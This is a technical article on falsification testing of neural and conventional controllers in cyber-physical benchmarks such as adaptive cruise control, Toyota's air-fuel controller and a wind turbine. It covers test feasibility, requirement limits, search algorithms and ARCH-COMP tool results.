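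In *Computationally Efficient Safety Falsification of Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues call a distance safe if the ego car can definitely avoid a rear-end collision even when the lead car makes an emergency stop, and unsafe if it definitely cannot. They allow for a reaction delay and assume the worst case, in which the ego car accelerates fully during the delay. A counterexample has to start at a safe distance and end in a collision, which guarantees that a better controller could have prevented the collision.

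For the MathWorks model, an engineer can identify many infeasible tests with one extra simulation each, replaying the input signal with the ego car braking fully from the start until it stops. If the gap requirement still fails, no controller could have met it without reversing the car. If full braking meets the requirement, the test may still be one where no reasonable controller would have braked so early, because a controller does not know what the lead car will do next.

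It also matters whether the test started in the hopeless situation or reached it later. If a controller started at a comfortable distance and then drove up to within 55 metres of a slower car at 30 m/s, it caused the violation through commands it gave before the lead car braked, so an engineer who looks only at the commands during the braking would find nothing to improve.

Infeasible tests are easy to create by accident. When MathWorks trains its DDPG network, it places the lead car at a random whole number of metres from 41 to 100. The ego car starts at 10 metres and 20 m/s, so in 7 of the 60 possible starts the gap is below the safe distance before the first command. These starts may be useful in training, where the network has to learn to recover, but they are useless for testing the gap requirement.

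The lead car's signal can also cause a collision that the ego car cannot avoid by braking, because nothing in the equations holds a braking car at standstill. If the lead car starts at 25 m/s and its commanded acceleration is −1 m/s² for 50 seconds, it stops halfway through and then reverses. By the end it is going backwards at more than 24 m/s and is about 25 metres from where it started. Even if the ego car brakes fully from the first moment, it comes to rest further along the road than that, so the lead car runs into it. To exclude such runs, the engineer has to limit the signal or add a block that prevents the lead car's speed from falling below zero.

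Methods that trace or repair a controller's faults depend on feasible tests, meaning tests that some controller could pass. In *AutoRepair*, Lyu and colleagues state the assumption that the controller's decisions account for the unsafe behaviour, and *SpectAcle* relies on the same assumption. Results in *AutoRepair* suggest that this assumption is mostly reasonable for random inputs. A network with three layers of 10 neurons violated the requirement in 318 of 10,000 random runs, and one with three layers of 30 did so in 1,800. If both sets of runs came from the same distribution, infeasible tests make up at most about 3% of it, because the smaller network passed the rest, and most of the larger network's violations were avoidable. The assumption may not hold for falsification, which looks for rare and extreme inputs that may well be infeasible.

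### The version used for formal proof

Researchers who try to prove a neural cruise control safe use a different version of the benchmark. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues published it in 2019, and Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, still include it in a yearly comparison of proof tools. The equations are those of the MathWorks model with one addition, a term of −0.0001v² for air drag in the equation for da/dt. At 30 m/s it slows a coasting car by only 0.045 m/s². The other changes matter far more:

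| | Simulink version for testing | Version for proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car | follows any permitted acceleration signal | has a constant command of −2 m/s² |
| Starting gap | 40 m in MathWorks' model | every value from 79 to 100 m |
| Starting speeds | ego 20 m/s, lead 25 m/s | ego 30 to 30.2 m/s, lead 32 to 32.2 m/s |
| Duration | usually 50 s | 5 s |
| Requirement | varies | gap ≥ 10 + 1.4v |

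The testing version of the benchmark varies the lead car's behaviour over time, while the proof version fixes that behaviour and varies the starting state. A result from one version therefore does not transfer to the other. For example, a network verified in the proof version may still fail when the lead car brakes, accelerates and brakes again over 50 seconds.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe the aim as checking for a collision within five seconds, but their formula is stricter because it requires the full safe distance. The scenario is still mild. In the worst starting state, the gap is 79 metres, the ego car is travelling at 30.2 m/s and the lead car at 32 m/s. In five seconds, the braking lead car covers about 139 metres and an ego car whose acceleration command is always zero covers about 151. That leaves a gap of 67 metres, 15 more than the required 52, even though the ego car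 never reacts to the lead car. Any constant command up to about 0.9 m/s² would also meet the requirement. A proof for this scenario therefore mainly rules out a network that speeds up while the car ahead is braking.

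## The air-fuel and wind-turbine benchmarks

The limits for two other plants in Song and colleagues' collection, a petrol engine's fuel system and a wind turbine, are harder to judge than a ten-metre gap between two cars, which any driver can assess. For the engine, the loosest limit in use is almost 30 times as wide as the strictest, so a controller that counts as safe in one study may fail badly by the standard of another.

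### Why engines aim for 14.7

Burning one kilogram of petrol completely takes about 14.7 kilograms of air. A mixture with less air is called rich and leaves carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in the exhaust, while a lean mixture has more air and leaves some oxygen. The catalytic converter needs a little oxygen to burn off the carbon monoxide and fuel, but too much oxygen keeps it from breaking down nitrogen oxides. The converter removes all three pollutants efficiently only when the air-fuel ratio stays very close to 14.7. When the driver wants full power, the controller in this benchmark switches to a richer ratio of 12.5.

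*Powertrain control verification benchmark* (Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2014) turned this control task into a public test problem from Toyota. *Progress on Powertrain Verification Challenge with C2E2* (Fan, Duggirala and colleagues, 2015) describes its three versions. The most complex contains look-up tables, delays and switches, and the simplest uses polynomial equations. Later papers call the benchmark AFC, for "abstract fuel control". Its inputs are the accelerator pedal angle and the engine speed, and the controller commands the rate at which fuel enters the engine.

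### From the throttle to the sensor

Deshmukh, Ito and colleagues (2015), in *Piecewise-Affine Approximations for a Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark*, give the equations of a simplified version. Air flows past the throttle, a flap that opens by an angle θ, into the intake manifold, a chamber that feeds the cylinders. With p for the manifold pressure in bar and f for a cubic polynomial:

air past the throttle = 2 f(θ) √(p − p²)

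The cylinders draw air out of the manifold at a rate that depends on the pressure and on the engine speed ω, in radians per second:

air into the cylinders = 0.9 (−0.366 + 0.08979ωp − 0.0337ωp² + 0.0001ω²p)

The pressure rises or falls in proportion to the difference between these two flows.

The manifold makes it hard to time the fuel. Suppose the engine runs steadily at 200 radians per second, about 1,900 revolutions per minute, and the throttle suddenly opens from 10 to 15 degrees. According to the equations, the air flow past the throttle jumps to 1.9 times its earlier value. The cylinders at first draw in the same amount as before, because the manifold pressure takes about a tenth of a second to climb from 0.72 to nearly 0.92 bar. Once the pressure has settled, they draw in only 18% more air than before the throttle opened. A controller that matched the fuel to the air passing the throttle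 would therefore briefly inject almost twice the right amount.

Fuel is also delayed, because some of it lands on the wall of the intake port as a film and evaporates later. Suppose 30% of the fuel enters the film, and the air and the fuel command both rise by half at once. At first the cylinders receive 70% of the new amount plus what evaporates from the old film. This is 1.35 times the earlier fuel for 1.5 times the air, so the air-fuel ratio jumps from 14.7 to 16.3 even though the fuel command matched the air. Deshmukh and colleagues list this film among the effects that their simplified version removes or approximates.

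An oxygen sensor in the exhaust measures the air-fuel ratio after a delay. *LPV Delay-Dependent Sampled-Data Output-Feedback Control of Fueling in Spark Ignition Engines* (2021) splits this delay into the time from the intake stroke to the exhaust stroke and the time the gas takes to reach the sensor. Both times vary with how the engine is running. At 1,000 revolutions per minute, a full four-stroke cycle takes 0.12 seconds. The simplified version replaces these varying delays with a gradual response, in which the sensor reading reflects about 63% of a sudden change after 0.25 seconds.

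### The original controller

Toyota's controller sets the fuel in two ways at once. The feedforward part estimates the manifold pressure, computes from it how much air the cylinders are drawing in, and divides by the target ratio. It reacts immediately but cannot notice its own mistakes. The feedback part is a PI controller, a PID controller without the derivative term, and corrects the fuel according to the sensor. With e for the measured ratio minus 14.7:

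fuel = (estimated air / 14.7) × (1 + 0.05e + i), where di/dt = 0.03e

If the cylinders receive 10% more air than the controller estimates, the air-fuel ratio would settle at 16.2 without feedback. The term 0.05e quickly brings it down to about 15.5, and the accumulated term i then halves the remaining error roughly every 2.6 seconds. The ratio comes within 0.7% of its target after about eight seconds. This feedback is too slow to keep up when a driver keeps moving the pedal, so the controller depends on a good air estimate.

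The controller also switches between four modes:

| Mode | When it applies | Target | Uses the sensor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | about the first 10 seconds | 14.7 | no |
| Normal | ordinary driving | 14.7 | yes |
| Power | pedal pressed far down | 12.5 | no |
| Sensor failure | sensor readings are unreliable | 14.7 | no |

*Forward Invariant Cuts to Simplify Proofs of Safety* (2015) explains that the controller runs without feedback after a sensor fault because air flow is then the only measurement it can use to set the amount of fuel. In this mode, the 10% error in the example would persist in full.

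### What the network replaces

In the neural versions, a single network replaces both parts and outputs the fuel command. The network in *Benchmarks* takes the engine speed, the throttle angle, the air flow past the throttle and the measured ratio as inputs. The manifold pressure is not an input, but in the simplified equations it can be computed from the throttle angle and the air flow, as long as it is above half a bar. These inputs are therefore a reasonable basis for the feedforward part.

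A feedforward network is less suited to the feedback part because it has no memory and so cannot accumulate past errors as the term i does. If the injector delivered 5% less fuel than commanded in normal mode, the original controller would remove the resulting error within several seconds. The network could reduce the error by reacting strongly to the measured ratio, but it could not eliminate the error without giving the wrong command when the injector works properly. The usual tests do not expose this weakness, because Deshmukh and colleagues' parameter list sets the error factors of the injector and both sensors to exactly 1.

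Song and colleagues trained their networks by reinforcement learning. The reward rises as the relative deviation μ shrinks, becomes negative when μ exceeds a threshold, and includes a small penalty on the previous command to keep the fuel steady. The deviation is

μ = |ratio − 14.7| / 14.7

*Benchmarks* uses the same formula, also with a constant target of 14.7. This conflicts with power mode, in which the original controller enriches the mixture to 12.5 when the driver presses the pedal down. A network that does the same has a deviation of 0.1497, so training on this reward discourages a function that Toyota's engineers deliberately included.

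### Limits from 0.7% to 20%

The strictest limits come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition with a category for falsification tools. It names its engine requirements AFC27, AFC29 and AFC33 after the formula numbers in Jin and colleagues' paper (CPS Lab, ASU, *Falsification Problems*). *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists the current values. The table converts these and other limits into air-fuel ratios.

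| Where | What the limit covers | Largest deviation | Permitted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, AFC29 | normal mode, from 11 to 50 s | 0.007 | 14.60 to 14.80 |
| Competition, AFC27 | normal mode, from 1 to 5 s after a large pedal movement | 0.008 | 14.58 to 14.82 |
| Competition, AFC33 | power mode, from 11 to 50 s | 0.007 | 12.41 to 12.59 |
| Song and colleagues, steady state and resilience | 20 s in a row, and recovery within 1 s | 0.1 | 13.23 to 16.17 |
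| *Benchmarks*, recovery | return within 1.5 s | 0.1 | 13.23 to 16.17 |
| *Benchmarks*, permanent limit | the whole 30 s | 0.15 | 12.50 to 16.91 |
| Song and colleagues, hard safety | the whole 30 s | 0.2 | 11.76 to 17.64 |

The limits for neural controllers are 12 to 29 times as wide as the competition's. A network that held the air-fuel ratio at 12.5 would satisfy the 0.15 limit by a margin of 0.0003, even though it would use about 18% more fuel than complete combustion requires and would prevent the catalytic converter from working properly. A network that held the ratio at 16 would deviate by only 0.09 and satisfy every requirement for neural controllers in the table.

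Results for the conventional controller show how much slack this is. Duggirala, Fan and colleagues proved in *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge* that, for the polynomial version and two sets of driver behaviour, the ratio stays within 5% of its target in normal mode, and within 2% from one second after a pedal movement. *Cyber-Physical Specification Mismatches* (2018) uses the same 2% for normal mode. Its analysis of simulated runs also gives a range of 14.505 to 14.97 for startup, when the controller has no feedback. For the most complex version, Roohi, Wang and colleagues ran code generated from the model in *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark* (2017) and found that the desired properties hold for at least 98% of the possible starting conditions. This result is statistical and allows for failures in the remaining 2%.

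A violation of the 20% limit is thus a serious failure when the target really is 14.7. The absence of a violation shows only that the mixture stayed within very wide bounds, not that the network could replace the original controller, and it provides almost no information about emissions. "Hard safety" is a misleading name here, because a ratio of 17 mainly causes problems with the exhaust and how the engine runs, whereas a car that gets too close to another can crash.

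Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2019), in *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report*, say that the organisers chose the competition's limits so that finding a violation would be possible but reasonably hard. The limits are not an emission standard, so a controller that reaches a deviation of 0.01 fails the competition's test but may still be good enough for a car. To judge whether a network is good enough, an engineer has to start from the range that the particular catalytic converter tolerates. To compare two controllers, it would help to test both at a series of limits and report the tightest one that each appears to meet.

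The verdict also depends on the time window and the target. The competition starts checking at 11 seconds, one second after feedback begins. Song and colleagues check from the start, so a poor initial state can cause a violation before the controller has had time to respond. Duggirala and colleagues found that the ratio does not stay within 10% of the power-mode target of 12.5. The target explains this result, because a car that enters power mode from normal driving begins with a ratio near 14.7, which is 18% too high, and no controller could meet the requirement from the first instant.

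The same caution applies to Song and colleagues' falsification runs, in which even the original controller exceeded the 20% limit. If the pedal signals in those runs triggered power mode, the correct target ratio was 12.5, and a drop of only another 6% counted as a violation.

### The wind turbine

Schuler, Daher Adegas and Anta (2017), in *Hybrid Modelling of a Wind Turbine*, built their model at the research laboratory of General Electric. It represents a turbine that delivers 5 megawatts once the wind reaches 11.2 m/s, with the rotor turning at 12.1 revolutions per minute. These are its rated values. The power in the wind grows with the cube of the wind speed:

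power = ½ · c_P · ρ · A · v³

Here ρ is the density of the air, A the area that the blades sweep, v the wind speed and c_P the share of the power that the rotor captures. With the same c_P, the rotor captures 1.8 megawatts at 8 m/s and would capture 14.6 megawatts at 16 m/s. Below the rated wind speed, the controller is meant to capture as much power as possible. Above it, the blades have to turn out of the wind and let most of the power pass, because the structure could not bear the load.

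The share c_P depends on the pitch, which is the angle of the blades, and on the tip-speed ratio, which is the speed of the blade tips divided by that of the wind. The wind exerts a torque on the rotor, and the generator exerts an opposing torque through the drive train, which consists of the shaft and gearbox. The difference speeds the rotor up or slows it down:

J · dΩ/dt = torque from the wind − opposing torque from the generator

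Ω is the rotor speed and J is the combined inertia of the hub, blades and generator. The wind pushes the tower back, and the tower sways like a mass on a spring. When the top of the tower moves into the wind, the wind is faster relative to the blades than relative to the ground. The blades respond to a pitch command with a delay. The model describes this response with a second-order equation, so the blades may overshoot the commanded angle.

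Two conventional controllers share the work:

| Region | Generator torque | Blade pitch |
|---|---|---|
| 1: too little wind | zero, so that the rotor can gain speed | angle that captures most power |
| 2: below rated power | proportional to the square of the generator speed | angle that captures most power |
| 3: above rated power | inversely proportional to the generator speed | PI control of the generator speed |

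Region 1.5 is a linear transition between regions 1 and 2, and region 2.5 is a linear transition between regions 2 and 3. According to Schuler and colleagues, a turbine correctly sized for its site spends much of its time around region 2.5, so the controller switches constantly.

### Ten minutes of wind

The competition used this turbine with the wind speed as the input signal, between 8 and 16 m/s, over 630 seconds. It disregarded the first 30 seconds and checked four requirements from then on:

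| Label | Requirement |
|---|---|
| WT1 | pitch never above 14.2 degrees |
| WT2 | demanded generator torque always between 21,000 and 47,500 newton-metres |
| WT3 | rotor speed never above 14.3 revolutions per minute |
| WT4 | at every moment, actual and demanded pitch come within 1.6 degrees of each other in the next 5 seconds |

In the competition's fixed format, the wind takes a new constant value every five seconds, which gives 126 numbers to search over, compared with 10 for the engine's pedal signal. The wind can also jump instantly from 8 to 16 m/s, which multiplies its power by eight. Schuler and colleagues generated their wind with a turbulence model that follows the industry's certification standard. They warn of a trade-off between covering every possible wind and keeping the wind realistic. As with the lead car's braking, an engineer should check whether a counterexample uses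 an input that could occur.

The full load analysis that comes with the model is realistic but not thorough. It runs three random winds at each of 11 average speeds from 4 to 24 m/s, for 33 runs in total, without searching for winds that the controller handles badly.

Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021) report in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* that the wind turbine's Simulink file contains an alternative set-up, which takes the wind from one of 13 stored signals. They could not establish how this interacts with the wind that a falsification tool supplies, so they exempted the turbine from their independent check of the results. Khandait and colleagues' list for 2026 no longer includes the turbine. Anyone who reuses the file should first confirm that changing the supplied wind changes the simulated run.

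### Several limits and one learned command

Song and colleagues' turbine networks replace only the torque controller and leave the conventional pitch controller in place. In their random tests, the learned controllers did worse on hard safety than the original one. Song and colleagues suggest that a single network performs poorly when there are many requirements or several outputs. The turbine's network issues only one command, so the more likely cause is the number of quantities that command affects.

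Whatever the network does about one limit changes the margin on the others. Suppose the generator torque is 43,000 newton-metres and a gust raises the torque from the wind by a fifth. Holding the rotor speed would take 51,600 newton-metres, which exceeds the limit of 47,500. If the network stops at that limit, about 8% of the wind's torque is left to accelerate the rotor towards its own speed limit. The pitch controller responds to the higher speed by turning the blades, which takes time and may carry them past their limit of 14.2 degrees. A sudden large pitch command also widens the gap between the demanded and actual angles.

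The correct torque response to a change in generator speed also reverses between regions. If the generator speeds up by 5% in region 2, the conventional controller raises the torque by about 10%. In region 3 it lowers the torque by about 5% to keep the power constant, and relies on the blades to slow the rotor. A network has to learn both responses and where to switch between them. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because it combines all the requirements into one reward. Song and colleagues' reward weights them differently, so the network can increase its reward by slightly violating one limit to improve performance elsewhere.

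Their evaluation checks much less than the reward covers. The only hard safety requirement is WT1, an upper limit on the pitch, which the conventional controller commands. The network influences the pitch only through the generator speed. Too little torque lets the rotor speed up, so the blades turn further, while too much slows the rotor and keeps the pitch low. A network could therefore pass by demanding more torque than the generator can safely supply. Schuler and colleagues' list of important requirements includes rotor speed, torque and the load on the tower, but no upper limit on pitch. A test of a learned torque controller should cover at least WT2 and WT3 as well.

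### Two plants called WT

"WT" stands for the wind turbine in the competition and in Song and colleagues' paper, where the water tank is "WTK". In *Benchmarks*, "WT" stands for the water tank, which is a container with a pump and an outlet, and the controller has to bring the water to a desired level. Rates for the two "WT" systems are therefore not comparable.

If the abbreviation is ambiguous, the plant can be identified from the requirement. A turbine requirement mentions pitch, torque or rotor speed and runs to 630 seconds. A tank requirement limits the error in the water level during three one-second windows within the first 18 seconds. Song and colleagues permit an error of 0.2, while *Benchmarks* permits 0.86. Of these two sources of neural controllers, only Song and colleagues' collection contains the turbine.

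### The competition's own neural networks

The competition's AFC and WT models keep their conventional controllers, so the results on these models show how well a tool searches but are not evidence about neural control of an engine or a turbine. Two other models in the competition contain neural networks.

In the benchmark labelled NN, a controller keeps a magnet floating above an electromagnet. It comes from a MathWorks example of the NARMA-L2 design, in which a network learns to predict the plant's next output as one term plus another term multiplied by the command. The controller solves this formula for the command that should bring the magnet to the desired position. The engine's network, by contrast, outputs the command directly.

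The input signal is the magnet's desired position, which lies between 1 and 3 and, in the fixed format, changes at most twice in 40 seconds. The magnet is off target when its error exceeds 0.005 + 0.03 × the desired position, which is 0.065 for a desired position of 2. Whenever the magnet is off target between 1 and 37 seconds, it must return to within this tolerance in the next two seconds and stay there for one second. A harder version replaces 0.03 with 0.04, which widens the tolerance for a desired position of 2 to 0.085. Violations are then rarer and harder for the search tools to find.

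A further requirement, NNx, keeps the desired position between 1.95 and 2.05. The magnet must rise above 3.2 at some point in the first second, spend half a second between 1.75 and 2.25 soon afterwards, and stay between 1.825 and 2.175 from 2 to 3 seconds into the simulation. Ernst and colleagues introduced requirements of this kind in 2021 to test whether tools can handle requirements that can be violated in several ways. NNx is a poor standard for controllers, because a controller that moved the magnet smoothly to 2 would violate it by never overshooting to 3.2.

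The other neural model is a steam condenser, where a recurrent network must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. *Benchmarks* uses the same limits with a feedforward network, and Song and colleagues pair a condenser with a PID controller and with networks trained by reinforcement learning. As with AFC, the plant's name alone does not identify which controller a tool has falsified.

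## Searching for an input that breaks the requirement

Falsification treats testing as an optimisation problem in which a program searches the permitted input signals for one whose run has a robustness below zero. A signal can take a different value at every instant, so searching over signals directly would mean varying infinitely many quantities. Engineers therefore describe each signal by a short list of numbers, called control points, and the program searches over those instead.

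### The loop

Control points are usually the signal's values at evenly spaced times, and an interpolation rule determines the values in between. If the lead car's acceleration has control points of −3 m/s² at the start and 2 m/s² at ten seconds, a piecewise-constant signal stays at −3 until it jumps to 2 at ten seconds. A linear signal rises steadily and reaches −0.5 at five seconds. A third common rule, pchip, joins the points with a smooth curve that does not overshoot them.

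The loop is the same in most tools. Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues (2024), in *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification*, draw it as a flowchart, which amounts to these steps:

1. Fix the number of control points, their permitted ranges and the interpolation rule.
2. Choose a first list of values x.
3. Build the input signal from x.
4. Simulate the closed loop on that signal.
5. Compute the robustness ρ of the run.
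6. If ρ < 0, stop and return the signal as a counterexample.
7. If the simulation budget is spent, stop without a result.
8. Otherwise choose a new x, using the lists and scores so far, and go back to step 3.

Search algorithms differ mainly in step 8. Most treat the plant and controller as a black box, using only the score each list produced.

### What the control points rule out

Step 1 decides which violations the search can find at all. Take a loop whose controller overcorrects, so that an error d becomes −0.8d at the next step, while a disturbance u between −1 and 1 adds to it:

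next d = −0.8d + u

The error starts at 0 and must stay between −3 and 3 for 20 steps. With a piecewise-constant disturbance, the largest error that any choice of values can produce is:

| Control points | Steps per value | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1 | 4.9 |

Only the last format can break the requirement. A disturbance that alternates between 1 and −1 makes the error larger with each switch and takes it past 3 at the fifth step. Ten control points do worse than four, because a value held for two steps largely cancels its own effect. Even a million simulations with ten control points would find no violation, because none exists in that format, although the system is unsafe.

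Using 20 control points also makes the search harder, because it has to get 20 numbers right. A pulse signal, which switches between a low and a high value, can describe the dangerous disturbance with only three numbers (low, high and period).

The same effect appears in a real benchmark, the steam condenser with a recurrent neural network. Ramezani and colleagues tried pulses, sine waves and piecewise signals on 44 requirements, with five runs each and up to 1,000 simulations per run. No sine wave or piecewise signal pushed the condenser's pressure outside its limits. Pulses with three free numbers did so in all five runs under the best search algorithm, after 126 simulations on average. With five free numbers, the same algorithm succeeded in three runs and needed 432 simulations. They tried pulses because an earlier counterexample for this plant had switched between the extremes of the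 input range.

Of the signal formats tested, sine waves covered the most of the space of possible signals but were less effective than pulses at finding violations, so good input coverage is a poor guide to whether a test will find faults.

The number of control points also affects whether a search finds a violation that exists. *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) gives results for the car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The tool Breach begins by trying extreme values. When its team described the throttle by three values and the brake by two, there were 32 combinations of extremes, and Breach found a violation in all 50 runs, after 11 simulations on average. The competition's fixed format uses ten values for each pedal, which gives over a million combinations. Breach tried at most 64 of them and found no violation in any of its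 50 runs.

### Choosing the next list of values

Simulated annealing changes the current values at random. If the new run has lower robustness, the search continues from there. If the robustness is higher by Δ, the search still moves with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls over time. For Δ = 2, that probability is 61% at T = 4 and 2% at T = 0.5, so the search becomes less likely to accept higher robustness as it proceeds. The probability also depends on the units. If the margin is a speed and the engineer switches from m/s to km/h, Δ becomes 7.2 and the probability at T = 4 drops from 61% to 17%.

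Nelder-Mead keeps one more candidate than there are control points. With two control points, the candidates form a triangle. The algorithm replaces the worst corner with its mirror image on the far side of the other two, goes further in that direction if this helps, and shrinks the triangle if it doesn't. It tends to settle in the nearest low point, so the result depends heavily on where it starts. In 2020, the Matlab toolbox Breach therefore first tested up to 64 combinations of extreme values, added evenly scattered samples until it had 100, and started Nelder-Mead from the best.

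Ernst and colleagues point out that a problem Breach consistently solves in under 100 simulations is probably easy, because the optimiser has not yet started. For example, the wind turbine's limits on pitch, torque and rotor speed were each violated at the third simulation in every run. The extreme inputs are unrealistically abrupt changes in the wind, so we learn little from these violations about how hard a realistic search would be.

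CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by robustness, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. If the best candidates combine early braking with late acceleration, later batches vary mostly along that combination. The algorithm uses only the ranking, so multiplying every score by 3.6 does not affect the search. A requirement that mixes metres with metres per second can still mislead the search, because the mixture affects the ranking.

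Bayesian optimisation uses more computation to choose each input, to reduce the number of simulations. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the robustness scores so far. The model gives a predicted robustness and an uncertainty for every untried candidate. One common rule picks the candidate with the lowest value of prediction minus uncertainty. If candidate P has a prediction of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and candidate Q has a prediction of 4 and an uncertainty of 2, the values are 2.5 for P and 2 for Q. The search tries Q next because its greater uncertainty outweighs its higher predicted robustness.

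S-TaLiRo, another Matlab toolbox, used SOAR (stochastic optimisation with adaptive restarts) in the 2020 competition. SOAR combines global and local learning and restarts its local search from new points. S-TaLiRo's Python successor, Ψ-TaLiRo, uses a version of Bayesian optimisation that searches for inputs that break any of a model's requirements, and drops each requirement once it finds an input that breaks it.

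Ramezani and colleagues' results suggest that such refinements matter for a minority of requirements. When each piecewise-constant signal was described by three numbers, a method that only alternated between extreme and random values succeeded in 200 of 220 runs, and the best optimiser succeeded in 213.

### Choosing the input during the run

FalStar builds the input signal in time order, whereas the methods described so far fix the whole signal before the simulation begins. Each node of a search tree stands for the inputs up to some moment, and each branch for a range of values in the next segment. Monte Carlo tree search favours branches that have led to low robustness, with a bonus for branches it has seldom tried, and a numerical optimiser then picks exact values within the chosen ranges. This suits problems in which an early input has to put the system in a state where a later one can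 break the requirement.

ForeSee, FalStar's successor, applies the tree search to the requirement. It computes QB-robustness, a score that uses the margin of one chosen atom and only the true or false values of the others. The tree search selects the atom, and CMA-ES searches for an input that violates it for ten generations before the tree search selects again.

Reinforcement learning can also control the input, with the tester's network playing the part of a hostile environment. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let a network observe the plant's output at each step and choose the next input value. For a requirement of the form "always φ", the reward at each step is

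r = e^(−ρ) − 1

where ρ is the current robustness of φ. A margin of 2 gives −0.86, a margin of 0.1 gives −0.10 and a violation by 1 gives 1.72, so the network gains most by pushing the plant past the limit.

Akazaki and colleagues compared two learning algorithms with simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly resamples around its best candidates. Each method had 20 attempts of up to 200 simulations to break a requirement on a car with automatic transmission. When the requirement was a speed limit over the whole run, one learning algorithm succeeded in every attempt and the other in 65%, while both older methods always failed. For a requirement about gear changes, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 85% of attempts and the learning algorithms in 75% and 10%. Gears take only a few discrete values, which gives a learning algorithm little information to guide its search.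 The results for each method use the best of several step lengths and don't count the simulations needed to find it.

In 2020 falsify, a tool based on this work, reported a violation of the floating magnet's requirement in the first simulation of each of its 50 runs. This was probably because it changed the magnet's desired position every second, although the rules for freely chosen inputs required at least three seconds between jumps. The magnet needs time to settle, so it is unlikely to meet the requirement if the target keeps moving.

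### Searching backwards from a collision

Collisions are rare when a cruise control is reasonably good, so a search that starts from ordinary traffic may never get near one. Koschi and colleagues' program instead searches backward from states in which a rear-end collision is unavoidable if the lead car brakes fully. It steps back 0.1 seconds at a time, looking for earlier states that could have led there, until it reaches one from which a good controller could have avoided the crash.

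Nobody can run a black-box controller in reverse, so the program guesses the ego car's earlier commands at random and checks each guess by simulating forwards with the real controller. It discards the guess if the controller doesn't drive the car into an unavoidable collision.

Koschi and colleagues tested this on three conventional cruise controls, with 100 runs each:

| Controller | Backward search | Forward search | Random testing |
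|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional-integral | 100 collisions | 94 | 1 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 100 | 13 | 11 |
| With collision avoidance | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The forward search in the table also checks for unavoidable collisions and makes the lead car brake as soon as it finds one. Without this addition, it found no collisions. The backward search took under half a second on average. It also exposed an error in the generated code of a fourth controller, which was designed with a formal safety guarantee. After the team corrected the error, the backward search found no further collisions.

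Backward search needs more access than the other methods, because the tester must be able to start the simulator in any state. A controller with memory, such as a recurrent network, would also need a plausible internal state for each start. Because the search isn't tied to a fixed starting state, it may find dangerous situations that can't be reached from the one the benchmark uses. MathWorks' cruise control, for example, always starts 40 metres behind a faster car.

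### How the competition compares tools

At ARCH-COMP 2020, each tool had 50 runs per requirement and 300 simulations per run. According to Khandait and colleagues, the 2026 edition allowed ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations. Teams use their own computers, so the competition counts simulations rather than computing time.

Inputs fall into two classes. In instance 1, teams choose their own control points and interpolation, as long as the choice is reasonable and doesn't build in knowledge of the solution. In instance 2, the input format is fixed and piecewise constant. The engine benchmark has only the fixed format, with ten values for the pedal angle and one constant engine speed. The magnet's fixed format has three values.

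Since 2021 the organisers have also validated results. Teams submit the signals they found, and the organisers check that each stays within the permitted range and violates the requirement. The validator rejected some of the engine inputs from the tool ARIsTEO because the export to a text file had rounded slightly lower pedal angles up to exactly 61.2 degrees, which the rules exclude.

Validation is worthwhile. In 2020, before validation was introduced, ARIsTEO's entry listed a violation of the steam condenser's requirement in the first simulation of each of its 50 runs. In 2026, the same tool found no violations in ten runs of 1,500 simulations.

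The competition's main measures are the falsification rate and the mean number of simulations in successful runs. Because the mean excludes failed runs, it makes tools that rarely succeed look more efficient than they are. On the harder magnet requirement in 2026, ARIsTEO succeeded in four runs with a mean of 358 simulations, and ForeSee succeeded in five with a mean of 809. If each failed run is counted as the full 1,500 simulations, ARIsTEO used about 2,600 simulations per violation and ForeSee about 2,300.

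### Results for the engine and the magnet

The table gives the 2026 results in the fixed format, as the number of successful runs out of ten and the mean number of simulations. ATheNA uses simulated annealing. ARIsTEO and FlexiFal search an approximation of the system that takes less compute to simulate, then check what they find on the original system. GLLMPro uses a large language model, GPT-5, to generate the next inputs.

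| Tool | AFC27 | AFC29 | AFC33 | Magnet | Magnet, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0 | 10 / 25.1 | 0 | 10 / 277.2 | no entry |
| ARIsTEO | 10 / 5.9 | 10 / 3.5 | 0 | 10 / 129.2 | 4 / 357.8 |
| ATheNA | 9 / 242.2 | 10 / 16.4 | 0 | 10 / 52.9 | 1 / 305.0 |
| FlexiFal | 10 / 32.6 | 10 / 200.0 | 10 / 170.0 | no entry | no entry |
| ForeSee | 10 / 2.5 | 10 / 1.0 | 10 / 1.0 | 10 / 126.6 | 5 / 808.8 |
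| GLLMPro | 10 / 1.3 | 10 / 1.1 | no entry | 10 / 158.2 | 10 / 170.1 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 / 101.8 | 10 / 9.1 | 0 | 10 / 75.9 | 0 |

The results for AFC33, the power-mode limit, show most clearly the risk of relying on one tool. ForeSee found a violation in the first simulation of every run, and validation confirmed all ten counterexamples. Random testing and three other tools found none in 1,500 simulations per run.

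The zero for random testing on AFC27 looks doubtful. This requirement applies after the pedal jumps from below 8.8 degrees to above 40, or the reverse. Each change of value in a random signal has a 10% chance of being such a jump, and seven changes fall within the checked period, so nearly half of random signals contain one. If most of those runs broke the limit, random testing would need two or three simulations, about as many as ForeSee. Ψ-TaLiRo's mean of 101.8 is also odd, because the tool begins with 100 samples and seems to have found its violation almost immediately after them. The teams may have tested slightly different set-ups.

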